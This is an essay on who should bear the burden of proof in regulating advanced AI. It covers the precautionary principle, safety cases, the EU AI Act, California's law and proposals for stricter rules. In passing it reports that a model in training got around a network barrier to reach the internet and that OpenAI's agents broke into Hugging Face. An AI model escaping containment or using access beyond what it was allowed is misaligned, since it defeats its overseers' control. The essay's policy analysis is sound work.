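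People who ask whether the evidence of danger is strong enough to act on should say which action they mean, because the same evidence might justify an inspection but not a ban.

Some precautions are worth taking even if the danger is almost certainly imaginary. In 1969 the commissioners of Skamania County, Washington, made it a crime to kill a Bigfoot, with a fine of up to $10,000. They said armed hunters looking for the animal were endangering people in the woods. The law cost very little and protected campers whether or not Bigfoot existed. Similarly, an AI company that guards its models against theft makes it harder for rivals to copy its work, which benefits the company even if no model could ever cause a catastrophe.

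### Enormous imagined losses

The rule gives absurd results if people can make up the size of the loss. Suppose a man warns that a new chatbot could somehow permanently destroy everything people value, and he puts the loss at a trillion trillion dollars. If he has one chance in a trillion of being right, and a ban would remove a thousandth of the risk, the expected benefit of the ban is $1 billion. He can make that benefit as large as he likes by naming a larger loss.

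His opponent might likewise say that the chatbot could be the only thing that saves humanity from a future plague, so banning it could cause an equally vast loss. The rule would then recommend both banning the chatbot and allowing it, although neither person has offered any evidence.

The plausibility of the harm still matters, as in Pigliucci and Boudry's example of mobile phones and cancer. They also observe that people who argue about precautions often agree on how bad the event would be. Nearly everyone thinks the melting of the Antarctic ice sheet would be disastrous, for example, and they argue mostly about how likely it is. Similarly, hardly anyone in the AI debate defends human extinction, so making it sound worse does little to settle the dispute.

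The median estimate of 5 per cent in the survey of AI researchers is too large to dismiss just by comparing it with Pascal's wager, even if a critic thinks it is much too high. The comparison works better against someone who concedes that the chance is one in a trillion and then multiplies it by all the people who might ever live.

### The precautionary principle in law

In the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, governments agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is the best-known form of the precautionary principle. It still leaves governments to judge whether a particular measure is worth its cost.

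That excuse is ruled out because proof of an irreversible harm may come too late. During climate negotiations in 1991, when the science was less settled than it is now, a representative of small island states said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle obliges states to regulate the threat AI may pose to human survival. Other lawyers think it only permits governments to act. Even that permission is useful to a government that wants restrictions. In a trade dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that a country may base its health policy on the view of a respected minority of scientists.

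The most demanding interpretation of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to carry out a dangerous activity must first show that it is safe. Druzin and colleagues would like to apply this interpretation to AI but concede that it lacks enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river. It held that a precautionary approach might help to interpret their treaty, but did not accept that the approach reversed the burden of proof.

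States can still agree to reverse the burden of proof for a particular activity. Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, countries that wanted to keep the option of dumping radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that it would not endanger people or marine life. No treaty does the same for advanced AI.

### Why developers might bear the burden

In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to look again at French nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The court refused, but Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented. He reasoned that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it and so should have to show that the danger is not real. Druzin and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to AI developers.

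OpenAI has published figures on how its models' "perplexity" has changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI wants developers to use it as a common measure of progress. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. If regulators had to prove that a model had become dangerously capable, they would depend on the company for much of their evidence.

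Developers also choose to create the risk and earn money from it, while most of those who would suffer from a catastrophe have no say. It seems unfair to ask those people to prove the danger at their own expense.

These arguments more clearly support a duty to share information than a duty to prove safety. If inspectors could see everything the company's staff can see, they might be able to carry the burden of proof themselves. Druzin and colleagues go further and say that no AI product should go on sale until its possible harms are "fully understood". No maker of a complicated product could meet that standard, so in practice it would ban the sale of AI products.

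### Uncertain, therefore safe

Opponents of precaution sometimes argue that AI is too unpredictable to worry about. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody at the start foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He described extinction as a distant possibility, like every other future people might imagine, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

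Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, by asking readers to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would take their uncertainty about what to expect as a sign that everything would be fine.

Alexander considered several ways to repair Cowen's argument. One was to argue that extinction is unlikely because none of the about one hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone. But someone else could compare AI to a new, more intelligent species and say that each such species in human evolution wiped out the one before it. The fossil record is too patchy to show that this happened every time, but the two comparisons still lead to very different estimates of the risk.

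If extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes, its chance is 1 per cent only if all the outcomes are equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by thinking of more of them. Someone might also say that the chance is zero until somebody proves otherwise. Alexander compares this to doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

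Alexander's own advice, to start at 50 per cent when totally ignorant, has a similar flaw. Someone who knows nothing about three incompatible claims can't give each of them 50 per cent, because the total would be 150 per cent. Ignorance alone does not justify a probability, high or low. People do know some relevant things about AI, and they should argue from those.

Cowen's argument is stronger if he is uncertain about policies as well as technology. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, it is also hard to know whether a restriction would make people safer, so *r* in the rule above might be close to zero. That is a good reason to avoid expensive measures with doubtful effects, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

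### Why those who want restrictions might bear the burden

Delaying a useful technology can lead to deaths. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year through better medicine, and a new rule delays it by one year. A million people would die who would otherwise have lived. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than are lost, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000.

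Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent should support this delay if it would remove even one four-hundredth of the risk, while someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 should oppose the delay even if it would remove the risk completely. They can agree on every other number and still reach opposite conclusions, so much depends on whether either can defend their probability. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay.

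In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can reliably estimate the chance of AI extinction. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from records of past crashes, and astronomers estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and old craters. Forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable record or theory. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't help much either, because a forecaster who says 1 per cent when the true chance is one in a million will almost never find out that she was wrong.

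Narayanan and Kapoor add that in a liberal democracy the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that forbids a company to train a model therefore owes the company and the model's would-be users a reason they could accept.

However, governments cannot avoid judging the probability. A government that rejects a cheap and effective safeguard is acting as though the danger is very small, even if it gives no figure. The principle of liberty also has an exception for activities that endanger other people. A firm that wants to run a nuclear power station has to show the regulator that it can do so safely, and few people think this is unfair to the firm.

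Narayanan and Kapoor's practical advice is easier to accept. They recommend policies that make sense under a wide range of estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they favour collecting better evidence and making society more resilient, and they oppose strict limits on who may build powerful systems. The stronger security in the earlier example is one such policy, since it is worth its cost at any probability above 0.4 per cent.

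Restrictions may also fail because other people ignore them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. If a pause in one country merely handed the lead to a less careful one, it could increase the risk, and *r* would be negative. Amodei has an interest in this conclusion because his company would lose business if governments stopped AI development. But those who want a pause in one country still need to explain how it would affect other countries.

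### Whether building or not building is the status quo

Pigliucci and Boudry explain that the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on people who say that a new policy or course of action is harmless, because the status quo usually seems less risky. With AI, each side can say that the other wants to change the status quo. People who want a ban on superintelligence point out that nobody has ever lived alongside it. Their opponents answer that companies already train more capable models every few months, mostly without asking permission, so the ban would be the new policy.

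Both descriptions are accurate, but neither tells us which course is more dangerous. A factory that has put a different chemical into a river every year for ten years could call the eleventh business as usual, even though the fish have never been exposed to it. How well past experience covers the next step matters more than either description. Years of selling chatbots provide good evidence about a slightly better chatbot, but much weaker evidence about a system that can outwit its makers.

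Many proposals let developers carry on as usual below a threshold but require them to meet a burden of proof before they cross it. The threshold is usually an amount of computing, because models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals that would begin regulation at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations. The highest figure is ten thousand times the lowest, so people who agree that developers should bear the burden may still disagree about nearly all the models it would cover.

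### What tests can prove

Who bears the burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, as they often are with AI. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model probably can't help a beginner make a biological weapon if it can't answer hard questions about biology. A model that can answer them still may not be able to help, since making a weapon takes more than answering questions.

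A developer who must prove safety can rely on tests of dangerous capabilities only while its models score low on them. Once they score high, the developer needs another argument. For a regulator who must prove danger, however, a high score is not enough to justify stopping the model. A high-scoring model may therefore stay on sale if the regulator bears the burden of proof, and stay in the laboratory if the developer does.

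Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger, so he wants tests that would leave little room for doubt. One possibility is a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Researchers would have to design it so that nobody made one.

The policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to give "affirmative evidence of safety". Ideally, a developer would explain how its system reaches its conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil accept that nobody can do this yet. They suggest that developers might instead show that the risk is below a set level. Even that is difficult. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

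### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain decisions about building and releasing models. The developer lists the ways its system could cause harm, estimates the risk from each, describes the safeguards, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

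Safety cases put the burden of proof on whoever runs the dangerous system. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then required offshore operators to submit a safety case for each installation, and they could not operate the installation until the regulator had accepted the case.

But people can write a long safety case without finding out whether the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

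OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to training as well as release. It proposes requiring developers to complete structured safety documents before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power would be hard.

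A Chinese-language report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how safety review of a training run should work. The team that wants to train the model writes the safety argument. Someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, which the first team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and any one of them can stop the run. If staff do not respond to a high-priority alarm in time, training pauses automatically.

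Asking someone to write a dissent is a sensible guard against the Nimrod mistake, but the senior reviewers all work for OpenAI, which wants to train the model. Auditors and an internal oversight committee can examine the documents, but OpenAI does not need an outsider's permission to continue. In November, OpenAI repeated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage.

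On 20 September, a model OpenAI was training got around a network barrier and gained limited internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The halt is reassuring, but it was voluntary and does not oblige OpenAI or its rivals to do the same next time.

### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, the most demanding rules for general-purpose AI are in the European Union's AI Act. If a developer trains a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer then bears a burden of proof in the strict sense, because the presumption stands unless it gives the European Commission strong enough arguments that its model is an exception.

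Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the market. Developers do not need a licence before they start selling a model. They must show that they have managed the risks, and the Commission must find fault with their work before it can punish them.

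California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risks, follow them, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each. A company could comply by honestly describing a poor plan and following it, although publishing the plan would let critics point out its flaws. In 2024 the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. One industry group had complained that the bill would force developers to write "speculative fiction" about machines running amok.

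In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit the European and Californian rules. The risk assessments it describes cover models that OpenAI has released to outsiders. They cover models in internal use in only some cases, when the danger is that the models could evade human oversight. A model could do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

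The American federal government relies mostly on companies' promises. In June President Trump issued an executive order that lets developers choose whether to give the government early access to their most advanced models, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). In September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The auditor can check whether the companies keep these commitments, but no court can enforce them. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, praised such initiatives but warned that a single company breaking its promises could put the public at risk, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports.

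### Proposals for stricter rules

Several proposals would put more of the burden of proof on developers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

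On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that American law require developers to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the most advanced models. The same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

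| Proposal | What developers would have to show | Who would judge | What happens if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Not specified | Nobody may build superintelligence |
| Scholefield and colleagues | That models above a computing threshold pass audits of the model, its security and the company | A network of national safety institutes | The institutes can pause development |
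| Amodei | That safeguards have kept up with the model's abilities | The government, using tests by its agencies or licensed firms | The government can block training or use |
| OpenAI | Adequate safeguards before each new level of ability, starting with reliable monitoring | Left open | Developers should not go further, but enforcement is left open |
| Sanders and Casar | Nothing would be enough | Congress, which would set the ban | The ban is permanent |

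The Future of Life Institute's standard of proof is very high because it requires a consensus. Experts are divided about AI, so a sizeable minority of them could keep the ban in place. Similarly, if governments could not act until scientists agreed that AI is dangerous, a minority who disagreed could block action. A permanent ban sets no burden of proof, since no evidence about safety would lift it unless Congress changed the law.

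Amodei also wants to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). This would avoid some arguments over evidence, because developers would have to wait whether or not anyone had found a problem. It would also give researchers time to look for problems. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait and has put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

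In Amodei's plan, companies would be liable for the harm they cause even if they had followed every safety rule. This gives them a reason to do more than the rules require. But somebody usually has to suffer the harm first and then prove in court who caused it. That can work for a stolen password or a damaged business, but it can't work for human extinction because nobody would survive to bring a case.

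None of these proposals is law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas were poorly received outside his company. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders want to pass a bill, but the president has dismissed calls for regulation.
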